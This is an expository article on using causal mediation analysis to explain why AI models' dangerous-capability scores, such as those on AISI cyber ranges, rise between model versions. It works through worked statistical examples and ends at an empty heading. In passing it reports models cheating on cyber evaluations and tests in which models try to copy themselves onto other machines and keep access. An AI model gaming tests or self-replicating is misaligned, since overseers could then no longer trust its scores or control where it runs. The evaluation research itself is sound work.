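# Causal mediation analysis of rising dangerous capability scores in AI models

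## Rising dangerous capability scores and the question of what drives them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping a person make a biological weapon, persuading people on a mass scale, or copying itself onto other machines and persisting there. Developers run these tests on their own models, and governments run them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. New models tend to score higher than the ones they replace, but evaluators cannot tell why from the score alone. The new model may plan better, know more, or make fewer mistakes.

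Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that handles questions of this form. It divides the effect of a cause among the paths through which the cause acts. Here the cause is a model upgrade, meaning the change from an older model to a newer one, and the effect is the difference in score.

### How a test produces a score

Most scores are based on a set of tasks that the model either passes or fails. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard format in cybersecurity, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The model works as an agent, using software called a scaffold to run commands, read the results and try again. Results can vary between attempts, so evaluators run each task several times (usually ten in the *Trends Report*). They also set a budget of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes,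 and a run that uses up the budget without retrieving the flag counts as a failure. With K tasks and n runs of each, the score is the number of successful runs divided by K × n.

AISI measures other abilities on different scales. It grades written laboratory protocols on a ten-point rubric, where a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. For long cyberattacks, it builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own, and counts either the steps completed or the runs that reach the end.

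One such range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this model, from the US developer Anthropic, completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, and the other seven averaged about 18. Most of the six-step gap between the two models therefore comes from the three complete runs, so the difference in averages describes the change poorly.

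The newest figures come from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route deliberately left into the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, compares three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

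| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success rate rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. It stayed at 100% with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the median time fell by almost two thirds. Whether there is a rise to explain therefore depends on which outcome the evaluator chooses.

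Average scores can also obscure declines on individual tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 study of how token budgets affect scores, found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Three questions about the same rise

People who ask what drove a rise may have any of three things in mind.

They may want to know which sub-skill, a narrower ability that the task draws on, produced the gain. On Zero Energy, the obvious candidate is a new ability to do research. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's account of the test, quotes AISI's phrase for this: "original and experimental security research". But the behaviour and the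 success appeared together in the same two models, and deeper knowledge of the target's software could have produced both. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to change either the research ability or the software knowledge while holding the other fixed.

Another question is which part of an upgrade raised the score. The *Trends Report* attributes general progress to better algorithms, more and better data, and more computing power in training, with further gains from scaffolds and from models that reason step by step. A developer usually changes several of these between one model and the next, so an upgrade combines several causes. A model can also change without getting a new name. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint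 completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, that no model had solved before.

Knowing which sub-skill raised a score is not enough to determine which ingredient improved that sub-skill. If better planning raised the score, the planning may have improved because of more training on long tasks, a larger network, or both. Separating these causes would require models that differ in only one ingredient. Outside evaluators rarely have such models, but they can study what a finished model does.

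The remaining possibility is that the test changed. AISI measured the effect of the token budget on the 80% time horizon, which is the task length, in human expert time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate for the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. An evaluator who compared an old model at the small budget with a new one at the large budget would record a large rise, much of it due to the larger budget.

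Giving both models the same budget removes that error, but the gap between them still depends on the budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sensibly suggests that a raw score is enough where further spending would hardly change it, and that otherwise the measure should account for spending. AISI keeps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Such differences in elicitation, the methods testers use to bring out a model's full ability, can be mistaken for differences between models.

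A scaffold is part of the upgrade if the developer ships it with the new model, but a change of conditions if the evaluator swaps it between tests. The distinction can matter a good deal. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% over the strongest model with a minimal scaffold.

### The causal picture

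When both models are tested under the same conditions, the upgrade changes the score by changing three sub-skills: planning, knowledge and execution. Planning means choosing and ordering the steps, and revising them when something fails. Knowledge means facts about the field, such as how a kind of software usually breaks. Execution means getting each step right, for instance by writing code that runs. Each arrow in the diagram represents the effect of an intervention. For example, the arrow from planning to the score means that the score would go up if somebody improved the model's planning and changed nothing else.

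A variable in the middle of such a chain is a mediator. It may be a sub-skill or something the sub-skill produces, such as a written plan. An output like this is easier to work with because an evaluator can take it from one model and give it to another. The total effect is the difference in score between the two models under the same conditions. The indirect effect is the part that runs through the mediator. The direct effect is the part that would remain if the mediator had stayed as it was.

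In a hypothetical example, an old model solves 20% of a set of tasks and a new one solves 60%, a total effect of 40 points. When evaluators give the old model plans written by the new model, it solves 35%, so the indirect effect through the plan is 15 points. When the new model must follow the old model's plans, it solves 40%, so the direct effect is 20 points. These two effects add up to 35 points, and the remaining 5 are an interaction, a gain that appears only when better plans are combined with better execution.

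The term "direct" is slightly misleading because it covers every path except the one through the chosen mediator. In this example, it includes knowledge, execution and anything else the upgrade changed. The paths also affect each other, since a model with more knowledge of a system can plan better for it.

Scores can also rise through paths that involve none of the abilities evaluators care about. A new model may refuse less often, for example, which will raise its score with no change in skill. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of 6,390 records of test runs, found that problems including refusals and faults in tool use affected results. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which should block most of the path through refusals. Cheating is harder to exclude. A model that gets better at finding shortcuts in a test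 will score higher without getting better at the task, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Zero Energy also contains an accidental example of a mediator held constant. According to Thesis9, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started much like an attacker who already had a foothold. If all three models had this extra access, skill at gaining a first foothold cannot explain why two succeeded and one failed. AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately in the next version of the range.

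### What depends on the answer

Forecasting shows most plainly why it matters what drives the scores. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin. A curve fitted to total scores doesn't show what produced them. If a jump came from clearing one obstacle, such as a step that had stopped every earlier model, it may not repeat. If it came from working more steadily over very long runs, the next model will probably go further, and the current one may too when tokens become cheaper.

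Evaluators also have to decide what to monitor. Models' success rates on AISI's self-replication tests, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the rise was uneven across the parts of the task. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that in late 2025 the top five models were good at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access. Suppose a model passes four independent stages with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. It completes the whole chain about 7% of the time. Perfecting the first stage raises that to 8%, while doubling the third stage's probability raises it to 15%. An average over the four stages would not show that the late stages are the ones to monitor.

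Mediation analysis of an upgrade explains why the new model scores higher than the old one, but a developer choosing safeguards also needs to know which sub-skills the new model can't do the task without. If greater knowledge caused a gain in biology, the developer might remove dangerous material from the training data; if better execution did, restricting the model's tools might do more. But a sub-skill can be necessary without having contributed to the latest rise. For example, two models may have the same knowledge and differ only in planning, so planning explains the gain, even though both models would fail without that knowledge.

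Developers promise stronger protections when models reach certain capability thresholds. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its Preparedness Framework. One criterion for that tier is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. AISI considers that the Zero Energy results support the rating. The range had no planted route, which matters because the criterion concerns how a model succeeds as well as whether it does. Twelve successes out of twelve through a planted weakness or a scoring flaw would have been much weaker evidence. The range also had no security team watching and responding, so the result leaves open whether the models could stay hidden from one.

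### Where mediation analysis comes from

The American geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis around 1920. He drew arrows from causes to effects and multiplied the coefficients along each path, and he used the method early on to divide the variation in guinea pigs' coats between heredity and environment. In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny described a short series of regressions for testing whether one variable mediates the effect of another. Their method became standard in the social sciences, though it works best when effects are additive. In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland showed that the usual practice of adjusting for the mediator can fail to separate direct from indirect effects, and they restated the problem in terms of what would have happened to the same individual under other conditions. In 2001 the computer scientist Judea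 Pearl gave general definitions of these effects that apply to any form of relationship, including interactions. Jesse Vig and colleagues brought the method to neural networks in 2020, treating individual components of a language model as mediators and measuring how much of the model's gender bias each one mediated. The cause they studied was a change in a prompt's wording, with the model held fixed. A model upgrade changes the network itself, so a component of the old model may have no counterpart in the new one.

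## How an effect is divided among its paths

Baron and Kenny's regressions give the simplest division of an effect. One regression estimates how far the cause moves the mediator. Another estimates how far the mediator moves the outcome among cases with the same value of the cause. The product of the two slopes is the indirect effect. For a model upgrade with plan quality as the mediator, the equations are:

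plan quality = i₁ + a × upgrade + error

score = i₂ + c × upgrade + b × plan quality + error

The variable "upgrade" is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and i₁ and i₂ are constants. The indirect effect is a × b, the direct effect is c, and the two add up to the total effect. If an upgrade raises plan quality by 2 points on a ten-point scale (a = 2), and each point adds 5 percentage points to the score (b = 5), then the indirect effect through planning is 10 percentage points.

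The second equation has only one slope, b, so it assumes that a better plan helps the old model as much as the new one. This assumption is rarely safe, because a model that keeps making mistakes gains little from a good plan.

### An example where the slopes differ

Suppose a model succeeds at a task whenever it writes a sound plan and carries it out without a fatal mistake. Plan quality is the share of tasks for which it writes a sound plan, execution quality is the share of sound plans that it carries out without a fatal mistake, and the success rate is the product of the two. The old model has a plan quality of 0.4 and an execution quality of 0.5, and the new model has 0.8 and 0.9. Two of the cells below are mixed cases, in which only one skill has improved.

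| | Old execution (0.5) | New execution (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Old planning (0.4) | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| New planning (0.8) | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The total effect is 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. The upgrade raises plan quality by 0.4, so a = 0.4. But the slope from plan quality to score is 0.5 for the old model and 0.9 for the new one, so multiplying a by the slope gives either 0.20 or 0.36.

A regression with a single b gives a weighted average of the two slopes, with more weight on the model with more runs and more variable plans. With equal numbers of runs, the estimated indirect effect is 0.26. It falls to 0.23 if the evaluators ran the old model three times as often as the new one, and rises to 0.31 if they did the reverse. The models are the same in all three cases, so the estimate partly depends on how often the evaluators ran each model.

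Statisticians can add a term for upgrade × plan quality to let the slope differ between the models. The equation then fits, but they still have to decide which slope to use for the indirect effect. That decision requires a definition of the effect that doesn't depend on a regression.

### Effects defined by what would have happened

Robins, Greenland and Pearl all worked with potential outcomes, meaning the results that would have occurred under conditions that may never have been tried. The notation is compact:

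- A is the upgrade, with A = 0 for the old model and A = 1 for the new one.
- M is the mediator. Here M = 1 if the plan for a task is sound and M = 0 if it isn't. M(a) is the value it takes when model a writes the plan.
- Y is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Y(a) is the outcome with model a, and Y(a, m) is the outcome when evaluators use model a and set the mediator to m.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when model a works from the plan that model a′ would have written for the same task.
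- E[ ] is an average over tasks and runs.

The total effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at one chosen value for both models:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

If evaluators give both models a sound plan for every task, the new model succeeds 90% of the time and the old one 50%, so CDE(1) = 0.40. If they give both an unsound plan, both fail and CDE(0) = 0. Each value of the mediator has its own controlled direct effect, so an evaluator who reports one has to say which value it refers to.

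No controlled indirect effect exists to go with it. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the online copy of his 2001 conference paper, explains why: an experimenter can block the indirect path by fixing the mediator, but no variable can be fixed to block the direct one. His solution was to let the mediator take the value it would naturally have had under one version of the cause while the outcome responds to the other. This gives two natural effects:

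NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

When the new model works from the old model's plans, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.36, so the natural direct effect (NDE) is 0.16. When the old model works from the new model's plans, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.40, so the natural indirect effect (NIE) is 0.20.

The natural direct effect can be zero even when a controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, so the drug does nothing and the effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter gives aspirin in both conditions. Similarly, better execution would help a good deal on the old model's hopeless tasks, but only if someone supplied a sound plan.

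In medicine, the quantity Y(1, M(0)) is hard to measure because it combines two conditions that no patient can be in at once. Statisticians call it a cross-world quantity. Pearl remarks that researchers can rarely repeat a test on the same person under both conditions. AI evaluators can do this with models by swapping their plans.

#### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Pearl's natural indirect effect is the change in score when the old model moves from old plans to new ones. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect*, use the same name for the change when the *new* model moves from old plans to new ones, which is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 in the example. Robins and Greenland had called Pearl's version the pure indirect effect and Chen and Lin's the total indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple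 Mediators* uses the terms pure and total natural effects, which is the safest usage. A reader who finds a "natural indirect effect" in a paper needs to know which model was held fixed, because in this example one version is nearly twice the other.

Pearl's two natural effects add up to 0.36, less than the total effect of 0.52. He proved that the total always equals the natural indirect effect of a change minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. Here the indirect effect is 0.20, and going back from the new model to the old one while keeping the new plans lowers the score by 0.32, so the total is 0.20 − (−0.32) = 0.52. In a linear system without interactions, the direct effects of the forward and reverse changes have the same size and opposite signs, so the two natural effects add up to the total.

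#### The mediation formula

An evaluator with only ordinary test records, and no swapped plans, can sometimes still compute the natural effects. Pearl's mediation formula does this by reweighting the records:

NDE = Σₘ {E[Y | A=1, M=m] − E[Y | A=0, M=m]} × P(M=m | A=0)

NIE = Σₘ E[Y | A=0, M=m] × {P(M=m | A=1) − P(M=m | A=0)}

Σₘ means a sum over all values of the mediator. E[Y | A=a, M=m] is the average score in model a's runs where the mediator had the value m, and P(M=m | A=a) is the share of model a's runs with that value. The first line averages the difference between the models' average scores for each kind of plan, using the old model's mix of plans as weights. The second line keeps the old model's average score for each kind of plan and changes the mix.

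In the example, runs with unsound plans contribute nothing. The direct effect is therefore (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.16, and the indirect effect is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.20, as before. The formula is correct only under assumptions about confounding, which real test records may well violate.

### Who gets the interaction

The success rate can be drawn as the area of a rectangle whose length is plan quality and whose width is execution quality. The upgrade increases both. The extra length alone adds a strip of area 0.20, and the extra width alone adds a strip of area 0.16. The missing 0.16 is the corner where the two extensions meet, which has an area of 0.4 × 0.4 and exists only if both sides grow.

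When the evaluator upgrades the skills one at a time, the part of the gain that requires both upgrades is credited to whichever skill comes last. If planning is upgraded first, it is credited with 0.20, or 38% of the gain, and execution with the remaining 0.32. If execution is upgraded first, it is credited with 0.16, and planning with 0.36, or 69%. Two careful evaluators could therefore report 38% and 69% for planning from the same models, and more data would not reduce the difference.

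The Shapley value settles the matter by averaging over all orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a group whose members contribute jointly. For n skills, the credit of skill i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × {v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)}

S runs over every set of skills that leaves out i, |S| is the number of skills in it, and v(S) is the score when only those skills have improved. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the skills in S come before i. With two skills there are two orders, so planning gets (0.20 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.28 and execution gets (0.16 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.24, or 54% and 46% of the total.

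These shares always add up to the total, and they don't depend on an arbitrary order. However, no experiment would produce a gain of 0.28, because that number is an average of the gains from two experiments. The calculation also needs a score for every combination of old and new skills, which means 8 scores for three skills and 1,024 for ten. Researchers have computed such values for the components of AI agents by swapping them in and out.

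Another solution is to measure the gain as a ratio. The new model succeeds 3.6 times as often as the old one. Better planning doubles the success rate and better execution multiplies it by 1.8, whichever skill improves first. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the general rule that a ratio of success rates can be written as a direct ratio times an indirect ratio. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so planning accounts for log 2 / log 3.6 = 54% of the gain and execution for 46%.

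The interaction disappears on the log scale only because success in this example is a product of the skills. If the skills had added points independently, there would be no interaction on the ordinary scale, and taking logs would create one. The close match with the Shapley shares also depends on the numbers in this example. If the old model's plan quality had been 0.1, planning would get 73% by the Shapley value and 78% on the log scale. Ratios are also undefined where the old model never succeeds, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, because they would require dividing by zero.

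### VanderWeele's four-way decomposition

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, proposed in 2014 to stop arguing about where the interaction belongs and to report it separately. His decomposition has four parts, and it starts from a reference value m* of the mediator, which the analyst chooses. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes the two interaction terms as differences between potential outcomes. Averaged over tasks, the parts are:

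controlled direct effect = E[Y(1, m\*) − Y(0, m\*)]

reference interaction = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) − Y(1, m\*) + Y(0, m\*)]

mediated interaction = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0))]

pure indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

| Part | Reference: unsound plan | Reference: sound plan |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reference interaction | 0.16 | −0.24 |
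| Mediated interaction | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.52 |

With an unsound plan as the reference, the controlled direct effect is zero because better execution can't make an unsound plan succeed. The reference interaction is what better execution adds on the 40% of tasks for which the old model already had sound plans. The mediated interaction is what better execution adds through the extra sound plans that the upgrade brings. The pure indirect effect is what those extra plans would have added with the old model's execution.

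With a sound plan as the reference, the controlled direct effect rises to 0.40 and the reference interaction becomes negative. The interaction is negative because the old model has no sound plan for 60% of tasks, and better execution does not help on those tasks. Changing the reference shifts the effect between these two parts and does not change the other two. Percentages of the total are not meaningful when some parts are negative, and they are unstable when the total is small. This will matter for evaluators who try to explain gains task by task, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks.

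VanderWeele illustrates the distinction with gene variants that raise the risk of lung cancer and also affect how much people smoke. He took cigarettes per day as the mediator and estimated that mediation, with or without interaction, accounted for about 6% of the variants' effect. Another 55% was interaction without mediation, meaning that the variants did more harm to people who smoked, apart from any change in how much they smoked. The interval around the 55% ran from 8% to 101%, so its size is very uncertain. An analyst who looked only at the mediated share would have concluded that smoking had little to do with the variants' effect. Smoking here is much like a sub-skill that both models need but that the upgrade did not improve.

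### Several mediators that affect each other

Knowledge, which the example has so far left out, complicates the division because a model that knows more also plans better. Suppose the upgrade also improves knowledge and the figures above already include its effects. The old model with the new knowledge would write sound plans for 60% of tasks instead of 40%. The new model without the new knowledge would carry through 80% of sound plans instead of 90%.

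The upgrade now reaches the score by four paths: through knowledge alone, through planning alone, through knowledge and then planning, and directly. A path-specific effect is the effect of a chosen set of these paths. Pearl defines it by deactivation. The analyst leaves the chosen arrows switched on and feeds every other arrow the value it would have had under the old model. For two mediators in a known order, L (knowledge) and then M (planning), *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* gives a division into three parts:

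direct = E[Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0)))] − E[Y(0)]

through L = E[Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))] − E[Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0)))]

through M but not L = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))]

M(0, L(1)) is the plan that the old planning ability would produce with the new knowledge. The first step improves execution and leaves knowledge and planning unchanged, which raises the score from 0.20 to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The second adds the new knowledge, which improves both the plans and their execution and raises the score to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The third improves the planning ability itself and raises the score to 0.72. The three steps add 0.12, 0.22 and 0.18. This is one of many possible divisions, since four paths can be switched on in 24 orders.

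Isolating the path from knowledge through planning to the score is harder, because the analyst would need new knowledge for writing the plan and old knowledge for carrying it out, on the same task. Causal theorists call knowledge a "recanting witness" in this case. Pearl showed that ordinary data aren't enough to determine the effect of such a path, even without hidden common causes. An experiment on language models could at least approximate the effect by having a better-informed model write the plan and a less informed one carry it out.

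#### Interventional effects

Analysts often don't know which mediator affects which, or whether the mediators share a hidden cause. *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2017) addresses this problem by drawing mediator values at random from the distribution they would have under the old or the new condition, instead of giving each individual its own counterfactual value. With one mediator M, the interventional indirect effect is E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))], where G(a) is a random draw from the values of M under model a. In practice, the draws come from individuals with similar background characteristics.

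For two mediators, let p(m₁, m₂; a) be their joint distribution under model a, and let p₁ and p₂ be the distributions of each taken separately. Leaving out background characteristics, the first three parts are:

direct = Σ {E[Y(1, m₁, m₂)] − E[Y(0, m₁, m₂)]} × p(m₁, m₂; 0)

through M₁ = Σ E[Y(1, m₁, m₂)] × {p₁(m₁; 1) − p₁(m₁; 0)} × p₂(m₂; 0)

through M₂ = Σ E[Y(1, m₁, m₂)] × {p₂(m₂; 1) − p₂(m₂; 0)} × p₁(m₁; 1)

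The rest of the total effect is a fourth part, due to a change in how the two mediators are related. Vansteelandt and Daniel expect this part to be small in most cases, but sometimes it is the interesting one. Their example compares breast cancer survival among richer and poorer women, with cancer stage and treatment as mediators. If doctors take stage into account differently for the two groups when choosing treatment, the resulting effect on survival is included in this fourth part.

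The method gives a very different result for the example. The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the new model has the extra knowledge on every task and the old model has it on none, which makes the fourth part zero.

| Part of the 0.52 gain | Path-specific division | Interventional division |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (execution) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Through knowledge | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Through planning | 0.18 | 0.36 |

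Knowledge accounts for 42% of the gain in the path-specific column and 8% in the interventional column. The whole difference is the 0.18 that knowledge adds by improving the plans. The path-specific division assigns this to knowledge, where the improvement began, and the interventional division assigns it to planning, the last mediator it passed through. An evaluator considering whether to remove dangerous material from the training data needs the 42% figure, while the 8% figure is relevant to a proposal to stop the model from making plans.

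Interventional effects have a more serious weakness. They can be non-zero when nothing is mediated for anyone, as Miles showed in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022). One of his counterexamples, described in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022), adapts easily to a set of tests. On half of the tasks, the upgrade turns an unsound plan into a sound one, but the plan makes no difference to success. On the other half, a sound plan guarantees success, but neither model writes one. Better planning therefore wins no tasks. But random draws spread the new model's sound plans over all the tasks, including those where they help, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25.

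Miles accepts that these effects are useful for predicting what a change in the distribution of a mediator would do, but warns against reading them as mechanisms. AI evaluators risk this problem when they compare a model's average planning score with its average success rate, but avoid it when they match each plan to its task.

### Splitting the upgrade instead of the score

All the definitions so far depend on what would happen if somebody set the mediator to a certain value. This is easy to imagine for a written plan, but it is much less clear what the intervention would be for "planning ability" inside a neural network.

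Robins and Thomas Richardson, a statistician, proposed in 2010 to divide the cause instead. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) develops the idea from one of Pearl's own examples, in which smoking causes heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. To show why the natural direct effect matters, Pearl had asked how many heart attacks there would be if smokers switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. He assumed that nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure and that the rest of the smoke does not affect blood pressure. Robins and colleagues noticed that the intervention in this example is to remove nicotine from the cigarettes, and that nobody intervenes on blood pressure.

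They therefore split smoking into nicotine, N, and everything else in the cigarette, O. In existing data the two always go together, since smokers get both and non-smokers get neither. A future trial could separate them by assigning people to four groups, one for each combination. If Y(n, o) is the outcome with the two components set separately, the separable effects are:

separable direct effect = E[Y(n=0, o=1)] − E[Y(n=0, o=0)]

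separable indirect effect = E[Y(n=1, o=1)] − E[Y(n=0, o=1)]

The mediation formula predicts the nicotine-free group's result from data on ordinary smokers and non-smokers, provided that nicotine acts only through blood pressure, the other components don't affect blood pressure, and nothing else confounds the comparison. The trial can prove this prediction wrong, but no trial that varies only smoking and blood pressure could disprove a prediction of the natural direct effect in people. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) applies the approach to surgery and anaesthesia, which patients receive together, just as smokers receive nicotine and tar together.

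A model upgrade is also a package, and its developer could in principle build versions with only some of the components. Suppose the upgrade in the example consisted of training for planning and separate training for execution. The success rates of the four possible versions would fill the four cells of the first table (0.20, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.72). Nobody would have to define an intervention on planning ability, or even measure that ability.

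The method's results are harder to interpret when a component affects more than one skill. If the planning training also raised execution quality from 0.5 to 0.6, the version with only that training would score 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 instead of 0.40. The difference of 0.28 from the old model is still a good estimate of the training's effect, but it no longer isolates the effect of better planning. The developer would notice the discrepancy if they had forecast 0.40 based on the plans.

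Chen and Lin take this objection further. They require an indirect effect to be zero if, for each individual, either the cause doesn't change the mediator or the mediator doesn't change the outcome. Natural indirect effects always meet this requirement. Separable effects meet it if each component acts only through its own path in every individual. No experiment can confirm that condition, and if it holds only on average, separable effects can fail the requirement. Chen and Lin conclude that the natural effect is the fundamental one. That seems right for someone who wants to know the mechanism, but a developer deciding which kind of training to leave out can use the separable effect without knowing the mechanism.

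### When the "cause" is membership of a group

Evaluators also compare models that are not versions of each other, such as the open-weight and closed models released in a year. No single change turned one group into the other. Social scientists face the same difficulty when they study gaps between men and women or between ethnic groups, and they usually use the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa introduced it in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder developed it separately in 1973.

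The analyst fits a regression within each group. Let x̄₀ and x̄₁ be the groups' average values of some characteristic, b₀ and b₁ the slopes from the characteristic to the outcome, and k₀ and k₁ the constants. The gap between the average outcomes is then:

gap = b₀(x̄₁ − x̄₀) + (k₁ − k₀) + (b₁ − b₀)x̄₀ + (b₁ − b₀)(x̄₁ − x̄₀)

The first term is the part explained by different characteristics. The next two reflect different outcomes at the same characteristics, and the last is an interaction. With plan quality as the characteristic, the slopes are 0.5 and 0.9 and both constants are zero, so the terms are 0.20, 0, 0.16 and 0.16. The first term is again the natural indirect effect, the middle two add up to the natural direct effect, and the last is the interaction.

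The agreement is purely arithmetical. The decomposition describes a gap, and *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) stresses that it is not designed to answer causal questions. Closed models might have better plans and higher scores simply because their developers have more computing power. Giving open models better plans might then close less of the gap than the first term suggests.

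*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) offers a causal interpretation that does not involve changing a person's race or sex. The effect is the change in the gap that would result from an intervention on the distribution of the explanatory variables, and estimating it requires its own assumptions. Didden (2024) applied this approach to the gender pay gap in western Germany in *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework*. Using survey data from 2017, she estimated that the gap in log hourly wages would shrink by up to 86% if ten characteristics, including work experience and full-time employment, had the same distribution among women as among men. The corresponding question for AI is how much of the gap between two developers' models would remain if both had the same mix of plans.

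### Which quantity an evaluator needs

| What the evaluator wants to know | Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| What does the new model add for a user who already has a sound plan? | Controlled direct effect | 0.40 |
| What would the upgrade have added if plans had stayed as they were? | Natural direct effect | 0.16 |
| What would the old model gain from the new model's plans? | Natural (pure) indirect effect | 0.20 |
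| What would the new model lose if it had only the old model's plans? | Total indirect effect | 0.36 |
| How much of the gain needs both improvements? | Mediated interaction | 0.16 |
| How can the whole gain be shared out without choosing an order? | Shapley value | 0.28 planning, 0.24 execution |
| What would a different mix of plans do to the new model's score? | Interventional indirect effect | 0.36 |
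| What would one part of the training do by itself? | Effect of one component of the upgrade | 0.20 if it improves only planning |
| How much of a gap between two groups of models goes with better plans? | Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder | 0.20 or 0.36 |

If an expert attacker brings a better plan than the old model could write, the controlled direct effect is the relevant measure, and the natural direct effect of 0.16 would understate the added danger by more than half. The total indirect effect is the relevant measure for deciding whether to restrict the new model's planning, because the new model is the one in use. A forecaster who expects the next upgrade to improve only planning should multiply the expected improvement by the current execution quality of 0.9 and can ignore the shares of the last gain.

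For a single mediator, nearly all of these numbers come from the same four success rates (0.20, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.72). If evaluators publish all four, along with the results for fixed plans, readers can calculate the quantity they need. Readers can't recover the four rates from a statement that planning produced 54% of the gain.

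## When the division can be learned from data

Ordinary tests measure only two of the four success rates in the planning example, 0.20 for the old model and 0.72 for the new one. The mixed rates, 0.36 and 0.40, belong to combinations of old and new skills that never occur in an ordinary run. Evaluators must either infer them from test records, which takes assumptions, or run experiments that create the combinations. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. More runs of the same kind can't determine a quantity that isn't identified.

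### What the mediation formula assumes

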